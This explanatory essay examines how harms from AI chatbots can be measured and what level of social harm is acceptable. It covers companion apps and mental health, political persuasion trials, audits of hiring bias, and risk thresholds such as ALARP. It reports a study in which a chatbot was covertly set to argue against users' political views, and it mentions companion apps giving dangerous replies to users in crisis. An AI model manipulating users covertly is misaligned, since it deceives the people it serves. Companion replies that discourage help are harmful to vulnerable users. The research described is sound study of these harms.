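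Lawsuits can produce better evidence than news reports, because a court can order a company to hand over chat logs and internal documents. But a complaint contains one side's allegations, as in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI over her son's death, and a settlement can leave the cause undecided. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe their 18 cases as ones where AI "demonstrably contributed" to the outcome, but in their summaries the source for that link is the family in one case and a lawsuit in another.

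Companies need not wait for proof before they respond. Character.AI introduced suicide-prevention features after a lawsuit.

### Why the results seem to conflict

A chatbot could have no average effect on the public and still give dangerous replies to people in crisis and contribute to a few deaths. Most trial participants are not in crisis, so they never send the messages that provoke the worst replies.

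Trials are also too small to detect rare, severe harms. About 1,800 people finished Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. Even if none of them had suffered a psychiatric emergency, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600, by the 3/*n* rule. That is higher than the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent.

If a chatbot helps some users and harms others, the effects can also cancel out in a trial's average. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions and argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in, so some people do better and others do worse. Thirty interviews cannot establish how often either happens.

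Other findings conflict because the studies compared different topics and measured different outcomes. In Fang and colleagues' trial, discussing personal topics was associated with slightly less emotional dependence on the chatbot than having a free choice of topic. The trial measured dependence by asking about distress at being separated from the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance compared with politics, but they counted acting on the chatbot's advice as reliance, and people have more occasion to do that after discussing a personal problem than after debating policy.

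### What the companion app's makers could claim

The makers are best placed to make a claim about the app's replies. They could state that, in 1,000 simulated conversations with suicidal users, a named version of the app directed the user to help in a given share of cases and never discouraged contact with other people. They would need to publish the scenarios, have clinicians check a sample of the judge's decisions, and repeat the tests after each update. The results in mid-2026 suggest that many companion apps would fail. Such a failure is reason enough to change a product, even without evidence that it harmed a user.

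They could make a more modest claim about short-term effects. The trials have found no large average harm to mental health over three or four weeks among adults in the general population who chat for a few minutes a day, and other experiments have found temporary relief from loneliness. An honest claim would add that attachment can grow even as enjoyment fades. It would not cover children, since Kirk and colleagues and Guingrich and Graziano recruited only adults. Liao and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of American adolescents had used AI companions.

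Nobody can yet say with confidence whether chatbots harm or benefit their users' minds in the long term. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being, as one would expect if the app were displacing friendships. But *The AI Amplifier Effect* cites earlier research finding that people with weaker social networks were more likely to seek out chatbots in the first place, so the prediction alone cannot show how much of the decline the chatbot caused.

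A chatbot's makers could find out more about its effects than any outside researcher. They could randomly offer some heavy users a version that ends conversations readily and encourages them to see friends, then ask everyone about their friendships and mental health a year later. If both groups fared equally well, that would be evidence only about these features, because both groups would still be using the chatbot. To learn whether the chatbot itself does harm, the makers would have to pay some users to give it up for a year, and the users who agreed would probably be those who needed it least.

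## How can harm to groups and institutions be measured?

Harm to a group, such as women whom a hiring tool ranks too low, is easier to measure than harm to an institution because researchers can compare the group with another one. An experiment can compare people who use a chatbot with people who give it up, but it won't show what the chatbot does to an election, because both groups vote in the same one. To measure harm to an institution, researchers have to infer it from what they can count, such as false answers and changed opinions, or look for it across a whole society after the system is released.

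### From false answers to lost trust

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers what a model can produce, the human interaction layer covers effects on the people who use it, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment. Each successive layer adds context, but evaluators can work on all three at once.

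To measure misinformation at the capability layer, testers ask a model questions and check its answers against reliable sources, which gives a rate of false answers. Weidinger and colleagues point out that falsehood alone is a poor guide to harm, because some false content, such as a video of a cat scuba diving, is unlikely to be believed. They suggest also judging how credible the output looks and whether it concerns something important, such as an approaching election.

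A false answer misleads only if somebody sees it and believes it. At the human interaction layer, researchers show people synthetic articles or videos and measure what they believe afterwards. Such experiments can reveal effects that no test of the model alone would. For example, putting a warning label on some false content can make people more likely to believe unlabelled content.

Moving from misled individuals to a damaged institution requires further assumptions. Enough people have to be misled, nobody must correct them in time, and their beliefs must change what they do. Suppose that a million voters each ask a news app when the polls close. If 2% of the answers are wrong and half of the people who get a wrong answer believe it, the number of misled voters is

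1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10,000

The 2% comes from the capability layer and the half from the human interaction layer. Neither figure shows how many of the 10,000 will miss the vote or how much the episode will lower other people's trust in the result. Some of the 10,000 may still learn the correct information from a poster or a neighbour. At the systemic layer, researchers would look for missed votes in turnout records and for lower trust in public surveys.

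Occasionally, the path from an AI output to its effect on institutions can be traced within a day. In May 2023, an AI-generated image led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. Loss of trust is usually slower and has many other causes. A 2023 review of generative AI evaluations by Weidinger and colleagues found that most tested capabilities and very few examined systemic effects.

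### Political persuasion

Some of the largest experiments at the human interaction layer test political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could change people's minds on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

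People may change their opinions without acting on them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues therefore measured whether British adults would sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament after a conversation of about seven minutes (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). Signing meant going to another website and entering a name and email address.

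Both teams paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a general chatbot for their own purposes. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

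| Experiment | Sample | Form of persuasion | Effect compared with a control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | 76,977 people | Mostly one conversation | 12 points more agreement |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, in two studies | One conversation | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signatures |
| Velez and colleagues, open | 1,406 people | One conversation | 0.36 standard deviations; 21 points on a policy question |
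| Velez and colleagues, hidden | 2,566 people | Eight weeks of passing remarks | 0.034 standard deviations; 1 point on the same question |

The 12-point figure comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). They conclude that AI systems in experiments are often at least as persuasive as people without special expertise, but they found "limited systematic evidence" that AI manipulation is widespread or effective in the real world. Only about 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated, and getting material in front of people often costs more than producing it. Velez and colleagues' experiment, published nine months later, provides some of the missing evidence.

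### Why an experiment does not settle an election

The hidden campaign had little effect partly because few conversations offered a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers added a news story and suggested topics to create more chances, but the chatbot still raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered it. Politics is also rare in everyday use. In the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections, only 0.51% of American conversations with the chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting.

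The hidden arguments also had less effect on the people who did receive them. Velez and colleagues estimate that these people moved by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A few sentences about basic income in a chat about household bills are easier to ignore than a sustained argument. Participants still rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

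The large effects in the table may not last until polling day, since researchers measured them straight after the conversation. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot made people's views of social media more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later. Voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side. Most have firmer opinions about the candidates than about basic income, which the researchers chose because they expected attitudes to it to be easy to change.

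However, a small effect can decide a close election, and the experiment could not rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the hidden campaign's effect on the policy question ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Reliably detecting a one-point shift with the same design would take about 37,000 people instead of 2,566.

An experiment that measures opinions may also miss changes in turnout. In the petition studies, instructing the chatbot to supply plenty of information worked best for changing opinions and worst for getting signatures. The conversations mainly increased signing among people who already supported the cause. A chatbot could therefore affect an election by getting one side's supporters to vote, without changing anybody's mind. But signing a petition is much easier than voting, so the same may not happen with turnout.

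Even a reliable estimate of votes gained would not measure harm. If a chatbot gave voters accurate arguments and they changed their minds, many people would say democracy was working. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion. Anyone making an assurance case would have to define that distinction before counting any harm.

### Discrimination in hiring

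Discrimination is easier to count. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 language models pairs of fictitious job candidates with identical education, work history, age and gender. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively white American name and the other a distinctively Black one. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether they would give each candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, based on about 6,000 real job advertisements.

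Only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers reveal a bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap in its acceptance rates was therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%

or 2.12 percentage points. For comparison, an earlier study that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white applicants. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues regard a bias in either direction as unfair.

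The makers of the biased hiring tool could use an audit like this to support a proper claim, such as that acceptance rates for matched men and women differ by no more than half a point. This claim specifies a comparison group and a measurable gap. A sample of this size is large enough to test it, because the confidence interval for GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap extended only about 0.3 points either side of the estimate.

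The law also offers a threshold. In 1978, American agencies adopted the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Whether a gap of 2.12 points passes depends on how selective the tool is:

| White candidates accepted | Black candidates accepted | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.88% | 96% | Passes |
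| 8% | 5.88% | 74% | Fails |

The rule is only a first screen, and a company that passes it could still be breaking the law if it rejects someone because of race. But no comparable screen exists for trust in elections.

The audit would be only part of the evidence. Because the two candidates in a pair have the same work history, matched pairs cannot show whether a tool marks down career breaks, which women take more often than men. To find that out, the makers would need the records of real applicants. Gao and colleagues also tested models on their own with one fixed set of instructions, and a finished product may behave differently. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) warns that the setup of such a test can affect the result about as much as demographic bias does. The makers should therefore report several versions of the test in their assurance case, and repeat them whenever the model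 changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not cover this harm, because its scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which included bias.

### Are systemic harms "non-testable"?

Some harms cannot be measured by comparing matched pairs. On one view, systemic harms are "non-testable" because testers cannot establish what a model will do to a society by examining its outputs, however carefully. Fearnley and colleagues excluded systemic harm from AI safety largely for this reason. Weidinger and colleagues include it, but accept that harms to society "can only be empirically measured" after deployment, because they take time and many users to appear.

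People who test a model before it is deployed cannot tell from its outputs how others will use them. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of the model itself, and compare an AI model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, concludes that a model can pass every benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and still cause severe harm, for instance when a school introduces it without age-appropriate settings.

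The measurements themselves also have problems. Berman, Cooper and Deng (2024), in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that societal impacts differ between settings and have no common scale, so a standard list of harms will always miss some of the harm in a particular setting. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) collects benchmark results under the European Union's categories of systemic risk. It warns that experts may reasonably disagree about which benchmarks are relevant, and that a test of manipulation is hard to reword without changing what it tests.

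Output tests are still useful, even though these arguments show that they are not enough. A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, sensibly points out that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or its setting. Output tests are better at finding a cause than at measuring its effect. Velez and colleagues observe that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers. Auditors who asked it the same questions every week could notice when the answers began to favour one party, but they would not know how many votes that would change. They would also miss harms that accurate answers cause, such as readers abandoning the local newspaper that reported the facts.

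Finance offers a way to reason about harms that nobody can predict. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), economists who study banking crises now define a bad state of the whole system and measure how exposed each institution would be in it, instead of trying to forecast which bank will fail. One such measure, SRISK, is a firm's expected capital shortfall in a general crisis.

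An election authority could do the same for chatbots. Suppose that 5% of voters discuss their choice with a particular chatbot. If someone secretly slanted it and shifted those voters by 2 points, the overall result would move by 0.1 points. A shift of 21 points, as in the open conversation about basic income, would move the result by about 1 point. The range is wide, but the authority could calculate it before anyone slanted a chatbot and use it to decide which chatbots to audit most closely.

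### What could researchers detect after release?

The simplest method is to collect complaints and incidents. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a framework for identifying systemic harms from individual reports. Suppose that people born abroad make up 10% of applicants for a benefit but 25 of the 100 who complain about the software that assesses them. By chance alone, this group would make about 10 of the complaints, give or take 3, so 25 is a strong signal. In the scenario that de Troya and colleagues wrote about Dutch welfare software, nobody noticed such a pattern because staff handled each complaint separately.

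But one group may simply complain more readily than another, and reports, like other incident records, miss slow changes such as a loss of trust.

Staged release can detect some of these slow changes. A company could launch a product in some regions before others and compare what happens. Weidinger and colleagues cite research that made a similar comparison after the fact. It compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system.

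Suppose that trust in elections falls from 52% to 48% in a region with a new chatbot, and from 52% to 50% in a similar region without it. The second region shows what would probably have happened anyway, so the chatbot's estimated effect is a loss of 2 points. To detect a difference that small, researchers would have to survey both regions before and after the launch, and each of the four surveys would need

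*n* = (2.8 ÷ 0.02)² = 19,600 people

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the values used earlier for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Even 78,400 interviews would not rule out a local scandal that happened to break in one region as the explanation, so researchers would want many regions on each side.

False stories also cross borders, which makes the regions more alike and hides part of the effect. Weidinger and colleagues add that small pilots can mislead because some effects appear, or cancel out, only when nearly everyone has adopted a system. A staged release still limits the harm to the first regions while researchers look for it. A study that starts after a worldwide launch may produce results too late to prevent harm.

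The third method is to give outside researchers access to company data. They could then find out how often a chatbot raises politics, whether it gives different answers to different kinds of people, and how many users receive a false claim before the company corrects it. Without this access, researchers depend on what companies choose to publish. The figure for election conversations with Claude, for example, comes from an analysis by its developer, Anthropic.

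Belli (2026) explains in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that chatbots are harder to audit than social media because only the user and the company can see a conversation. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, has seen how easily platforms can withdraw access they give researchers voluntarily. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, and in 2024 its parent company shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring public posts. European law now gives researchers a right to some data from online platforms. Even complete chat logs would not show how anyone voted, so researchers would still need to combine them with surveys or a staged release.

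### Who answers for a harm with many causes?

All these methods are harder to use when several systems contribute to the same harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes harms that arise because everyone relies on one model from those that arise when several models fail together. It also describes harms that arise when a model becomes part of a large platform or an institution such as a court or bank. According to the paper, a systemic harm can be more than the sum of the harms to individuals.

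Suppose a good candidate applies to ten employers, each of which uses a tool that wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If the tools make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If all ten run on the same model and it gives her the same result each time, the chance is 1 in 10. An audit of any one employer would find the same 10% error rate in both cases, even though in the second case all ten employers reject the same tenth of good candidates.

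The model's developer could answer for the error rate, and each employer for relying on the tool without giving candidates another way to be considered. But no single company causes the shut-out or can detect it from its own records. Someone would have to track which employers use which model, most obviously a regulator. Similarly, Weidinger and colleagues make developers mainly responsible for testing capabilities, companies that build applications responsible for studying how people use them, and governments and other outside bodies responsible for evaluating systemic effects. Governments have a duty to protect the public and can monitor effects for longer than a product lasts.

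Blame is harder to divide when dozens of different chatbots each weaken trust in elections slightly. American law dealt with a comparable problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women sued the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but could not prove which company had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed the case to proceed and held that each company could be liable in proportion to its share of the market. That was reasonable because the pills were essentially identical. Because chatbots differ, the same rule would make a careful company with many users pay more than a reckless one with few.

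Air pollution regulation may be a better model. Regulators limit what each factory emits and separately measure the air that everyone breathes. For chatbots, an election authority could set a maximum rate of false answers to questions about voting, test every large chatbot against it, and survey public trust after each election. Each company would be responsible for its own error rate. If trust fell even though every company had met the limit, the authority would have to take responsibility for setting the wrong limit or show that something else caused the drop.

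## How much social harm is acceptable, and who decides?

An election authority that limits chatbots' false answers has to decide how many to allow, and it can't determine that number from a survey or experiment. Any claim that a system is acceptably safe raises the same problem, because somebody has to decide which risks people should accept, and people who agree about all the evidence may still disagree about that.

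### One safeguard, several rules

A hypothetical companion service has 10 million users and causes 100 severe psychological harms a year, such as psychotic episodes. Its engineers design a safeguard that makes the companion more reserved when a conversation becomes intense. The safeguard would cut severe harms to 40 a year but deprive 200,000 people of a modest comfort.

Suppose the company also knows some things that no real company could easily find out. The service prevents 120 severe harms a year among people who would otherwise have been alone. The 200,000 people value the comfort at £50 a year each. Of the users, 50,000 have a history of psychosis. They suffer 80 of the 100 harms, and would suffer 30 of the remaining 40.

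If benefits only have to exceed harms, the service passes easily. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, a figure based on the appraisal of new roads, and priced lesser harms by how people rate them against death. If a severe psychological harm is a tenth as bad as dying, the 100 harms cost £10 million a year. The service outweighs that if its average user values it at more than £1 a year. But the same test, applied to the safeguard alone, counts against it:

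benefit: 60 × £100,000 = £6 million

cost: 200,000 × £50 = £10 million

Under ALARP, the company would probably still have to add the safeguard, because a cost about 1.7 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. The £10 million may not count in full, because the court in *Edwards* weighed the mine owner's sacrifice, and here the loss falls on users. However, HSE does include consumers' lost convenience and choice when it appraises safety measures.

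*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) defends ALARP as a rule for AI. It criticises the European Commission's original proposal to reduce risks from high-risk systems "as far as possible", because the amount of risk society bears would depend on a vaguely defined "state of the art". Read literally, that wording would make the safeguard compulsory however much it reduced comfort. Feakins and colleagues also favour ALARP, for the most capable AI models. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns that ALARP can be too strict for new technology but also too lax, since there may be no practicable way to reduce a risk to a level people accept. ALARP therefore needs to be combined with an upper limit on risk.

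A company could instead promise to do no worse than whatever its service replaces. This service meets that standard without the safeguard, because it prevents 120 severe harms and causes 100. Many AI developers make a similar comparison. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they increasingly rely on "marginal risk", the difference between a system's risk and that of a chosen baseline, but use the idea inconsistently.

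*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) uses a stricter comparison, counting people as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. By that standard, the lack of the safeguard harmed the 60 people it would have protected, and the benefit to the 120 whom the service helped does not offset that harm. The public may also want more than parity. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) describes research in which people would accept driverless cars only if they were substantially safer than human drivers.

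A floor of rights guarantees everyone a minimum level of protection, however much others would benefit from lowering it. HSE uses such a rule for the top of its framework, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that regulations include thresholds for intolerable risk from AI. Across all users, the yearly risk of severe harm is 1 in 100,000. Among those with a history of psychosis it is 1 in 625, and the safeguard would reduce it to about 1 in 1,700. If the maximum allowed risk is 1 in 1,000, the company must add the safeguard to keep serving these users. If the maximum is 1 in 10,000, the service exceeds it even with the safeguard, and the company has to redesign the service or turn these users away. HSE uses both limits for the risk of death, but no comparable limit exists for psychosis.

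The last rule is fair distribution, which *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* requires. This rule favours the safeguard, because 50 of the 60 people protected belong to a group that makes up only 0.5% of users but currently bears most of the risk that comes with comforting everyone else. The company would also have to find out who the 200,000 are. If many are housebound, it might owe them something in return, such as help finding a human visitor. The company could apply the safeguard only to people with a history of psychosis, but it would first have to learn its users' psychiatric histories.

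| Rule | Must the company add the safeguard? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits exceed harms, for the whole service | No | The average user values the service at less than £1 a year |
| Benefits exceed harms, for the safeguard alone | No | The lost comfort is worth less than £30 a year to each person |
| ALARP | Probably | The lost comfort is worth several times £30 |
| No worse than what the service replaces | No | The service prevents fewer than 100 severe harms |
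| Floor of rights at 1 in 1,000 | Yes | The harms are spread evenly across users |
| Fair distribution | Yes, perhaps with help for those who lose comfort | Those who lose comfort are worse off to begin with than those it protects |

Most of the case for the safeguard could disappear if losing the comfort pushed just 1 in 3,333 of the 200,000 people into a crisis, because the safeguard would then cause as many severe harms as it prevented. Nguyen and colleagues report that some users of the companion app Soulmate experienced grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when it announced that it was closing. Having a companion become more reserved is a much smaller loss than having it disappear, but it might still push such a small proportion of people into a crisis.

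### Can many small losses outweigh a few grave ones?

The cost-benefit calculation assumes that enough small comforts can outweigh a psychotic episode. Many people reject that assumption. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle that fits two common intuitions. One is that it is right to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. The other is that it is wrong to let someone die to spare any number of people a very minor harm. On this view, a claim counts against a graver one only if it is serious enough in comparison.

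If the lost comfort is a slightly cooler goodnight message, it does not count against a psychotic episode, whether 200,000 people lose it or 200 million. But it may count if it means months of real loneliness, and then the number of people affected matters again. The company's choice of the word "modest" could therefore decide the case. *On Limited Aggregation* identifies the difficulty for this kind of view, which is to explain why adding up claims is acceptable in one case but not the other.

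The answer also depends on when people judge the risk. Beforehand, nobody knows who the 60 will be, and the average user would have to accept a 1 in 50 chance of losing the comfort to reduce their yearly risk of severe harm by 6 in a million. Many sensible people would decline that trade. Their choice may seem worse afterwards, when 60 people have become severely ill so that others could have a warmer companion.

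*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for theories based on reasonable rejection, such as Scanlon's. If people can object based on what actually happened, the risks in most public policy become hard to justify. If they can object based only on their prospects beforehand, the theory may recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under.

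In the example, the average reduction in risk hides a large difference between users. The safeguard lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 1,000 for someone with a history of psychosis and by about 1 in a million for anyone else. A user who knows she has such a history has a strong objection to leaving the safeguard out, even before anything has happened to her.

### Why physical safety seems easier

Engineers who test a delivery robot rarely have to argue about how much harm is acceptable, because regulators and courts have already made the main value judgements and standards contain the results. HSE explains how this worked for chemicals in British workplaces in 2001. One committee examined the scientific evidence and decided whether a substance had an exposure level that posed minimal risk to health. If it could not identify one, another committee recommended a limit that took account of what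 employers could achieve and what it would cost. Employers and employees sat on both committees, and the public could comment before the Health and Safety Commission approved a limit. A technician who measured solvent in workshop air then only had to compare the reading with the limit.

Sometimes the value judgement is easier to see. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Deaths in such activities had been rare, and Britain normally reserved licensing for dangers on the scale of explosives and nuclear installations. But the public supported licensing for adventure centres, and it began in 1996. HSE says this was because society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that offer young people challenges to help them develop. A company offering AI companions to lonely teenagers might expect the same treatment.

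Such judgements can last for decades. HSE said in 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but had no intention of changing the principles of its 2001 framework. American aviation rules allow no more than one failure that would prevent a safe landing in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which cites that figure, warns against assuming that regulators can set such a limit for the most advanced AI. Better estimates of risk would solve only part of the problem for social harm, because no regulator or court has yet decided how many psychotic episodes a popular product may cause.

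### Who could draw the line?

Developers know the most about their products and can change them fastest, but they also profit from them. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. The idea that governments alone should set them scored −0.42. The experts agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence the process, but they reached no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold.

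Users have seen such conflicts first-hand. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a user of an AI companion recalls a lead developer telling people who reported problems that they must have prompted the behaviour. The user also says the company deleted negative posts.

For now, AI companies mostly decide how much social harm is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists are setting risk tolerances that should be set through democratic deliberation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for signs that developers had asked the public or regulators how much risk is acceptable, and gave one developer a score of 0%.

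A regulator can hear from everyone and enforce its decision. Regulation suits companion apps better than politics, because a government that decides which political messages count as harmful may suppress its critics. Courts are more independent and have long experience of deciding what is reasonable, but they usually act after someone has been hurt, and they hear from the parties to the case. A user who became psychotic could sue the hypothetical company, but the 200,000 who might lose some comfort would probably not be represented.

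The people affected know best what a comfort is worth to them, but they don't all want the same thing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) compared participants in a 2023 forum on generative AI who had used ChatGPT with those who never had. Where the two groups differed, the non-users were generally more cautious, but the gap usually narrowed after they discussed the proposals together. Whoever chooses the members of a citizens' panel therefore has some influence over how much harm it accepts, though less if the members have time to deliberate.

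### What happened when people were asked

In October 2024, Stanford and Meta brought together about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to consider 19 proposals about AI agents. They read background material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted users to know when an AI agent was detecting their emotions and responding in human-like ways. They also became less likely to believe that AI would reduce loneliness. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* emphasises their support for personalised AI, provided it came with transparency and user controls. Both accounts may be accurate, but Meta could choose which findings to act on.

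OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger role for the public in deciding the details. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible replies to difficult prompts, and their choices agreed with OpenAI's written rules for its models' behavior about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested and postponed or rejected others. It acknowledges that participants judged replies in isolation, for example considering erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. The exercise gave them no way to say how much harm they would accept to get the reply they preferred.

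Australians have come closer to naming an acceptable level of risk. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 people expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. These answers concern deaths and catastrophes. "As safe as flying" doesn't set a usable limit for the companion service, because aviation has no accepted rate of psychosis or lost friendships.

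None of these exercises produced a threshold for social harm, but medicine has a method that might. Researchers ask patients to make a series of choices between treatments with different benefits and risks, then calculate the greatest risk patients would accept for a given benefit. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* did this for a cell therapy for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. If the treatment limited their daily activities only slightly, patients who were willing to make trade-offs would accept up to an 8% risk of dying from it for two more years without a relapse.

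The companion service could offer its users similar choices between a warmer version and a safer one. Their answers would be less reliable than the patients', since people find it hard to tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 250,000. The answers would also leave out anyone else who bears the risk, such as a user's children.

A threshold can be qualitative. Schuett and colleagues found that 32% of experts neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative. Nguyen and colleagues look for reliance on a chatbot that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, and avoid deciding how much emotional support is too much. A panel of users could discuss those qualities more easily than a tiny probability, though its members would still have to decide how many compulsive users are too many.

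### Consent, children and culture

Leaving the decision to each user respects adults' freedom to take risks with their own minds, as mountaineers do with their bodies, but users need accurate information to consent. Suppose the service tells everyone who signs up that 1 user in 100,000 comes to severe harm each year. A woman with a history of psychosis who agrees on that basis is running 160 times the risk she accepted.

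A user also cannot consent on behalf of the friends she stops seeing, and her own ability to consent may change. Someone who has begun to believe that strangers are sending him coded messages cannot reliably judge whether his companion is feeding the delusion. He could have decided while he was well how it should respond and whom it should contact. Letting people switch this safeguard off would preserve the comfort of many of the 200,000, but those who switched it off might include the people it was meant to protect.

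Most people want a stricter standard for children. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on surveys of more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, found that 54% considered AI companions acceptable for lonely people. But 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73.1% supported actively discouraging attachment. Parents were more likely than other adults to use AI companions themselves.

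People who agree that children need more protection can still disagree about when to intervene. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed parents and experts in developmental psychology extracts from young people's real conversations on Character.AI. Parents tended to see high risk in a single event, such as flirting or a mention of suicide, while experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm. If the invented company used the parents' approach, its safeguard would be triggered more often. This might prevent more than 60 severe harms, but it would probably deprive more than 200,000 people of comfort.

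Parents also wanted alerts about a wider range of subjects, including sex and drugs, while experts preferred to alert others only in a crisis. Some parents worried that companions would contradict their family's beliefs about sexual identity. An alert on that subject could do serious social harm to a gay teenager by exposing them to a hostile family. The young people had donated their conversations, but the interviews were with adults, so the study cannot show when teenagers would want others alerted.

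Differences between cultures raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. HSE accepts that a risk one society finds unacceptable may be tolerable in another, and participants in the 2024 forum preferred AI agents adapted to their culture or region. Adapting to local norms is reasonable for how openly a companion flirts or how readily it contradicts an elder. Cultural difference is a weaker reason to relax protection against severe harm, because the people who speak for a culture are often not the ones at risk. A company could set the same minimum protections for all its users and let local panels decide everything beyond them, but someone would still have to decide what those minimum protections are.

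### Does disagreement make assurance impossible?

People disagree about how much social harm is acceptable, but they agree on some cases. Hardly anyone would defend an AI companion that encourages a suicidal user, and few people would oppose a safeguard that prevented severe harm without disadvantaging anyone. A sceptic might say that "acceptably safe" means only that a system's makers accept the risk, but that overstates the disagreement. People disagreed about physical risks too, and HSE describes the boundaries in its own framework as the outcome of "much deliberation and negotiation".

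For the harder cases, a company can state its threshold. The companion service might write that no identifiable group of users should face a yearly risk of severe psychological harm above 1 in 1,000. It could add that its board chose this figure after consulting a panel of 40 users and 20 relatives, nine of whom wanted 1 in 10,000. A critic could accept all the evidence and still reject the figure. She could ask why the board overruled the nine, why no psychiatrist was on the panel, or why the company borrowed a limit that HSE uses for workers. She couldn't raise these objections if the company had written only that the remaining risk was "acceptable".

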